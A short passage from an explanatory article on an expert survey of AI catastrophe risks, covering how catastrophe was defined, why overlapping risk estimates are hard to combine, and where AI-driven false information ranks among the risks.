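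These figures are higher than the tournament's, even though they cover only five years, largely because the threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Read very literally, this definition would include the White House hoax, which briefly took more than $100 billion off share prices. The estimates are also hard to combine because many of the risks overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of the experts' beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

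False information is the category closest to the claim about fragile institutions, and the experts placed it among the five most severe risks. Even with practical precautions, they gave every risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%. False information wasn't among the risks above 10%, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%. That estimate covered false information from all kinds of AI.
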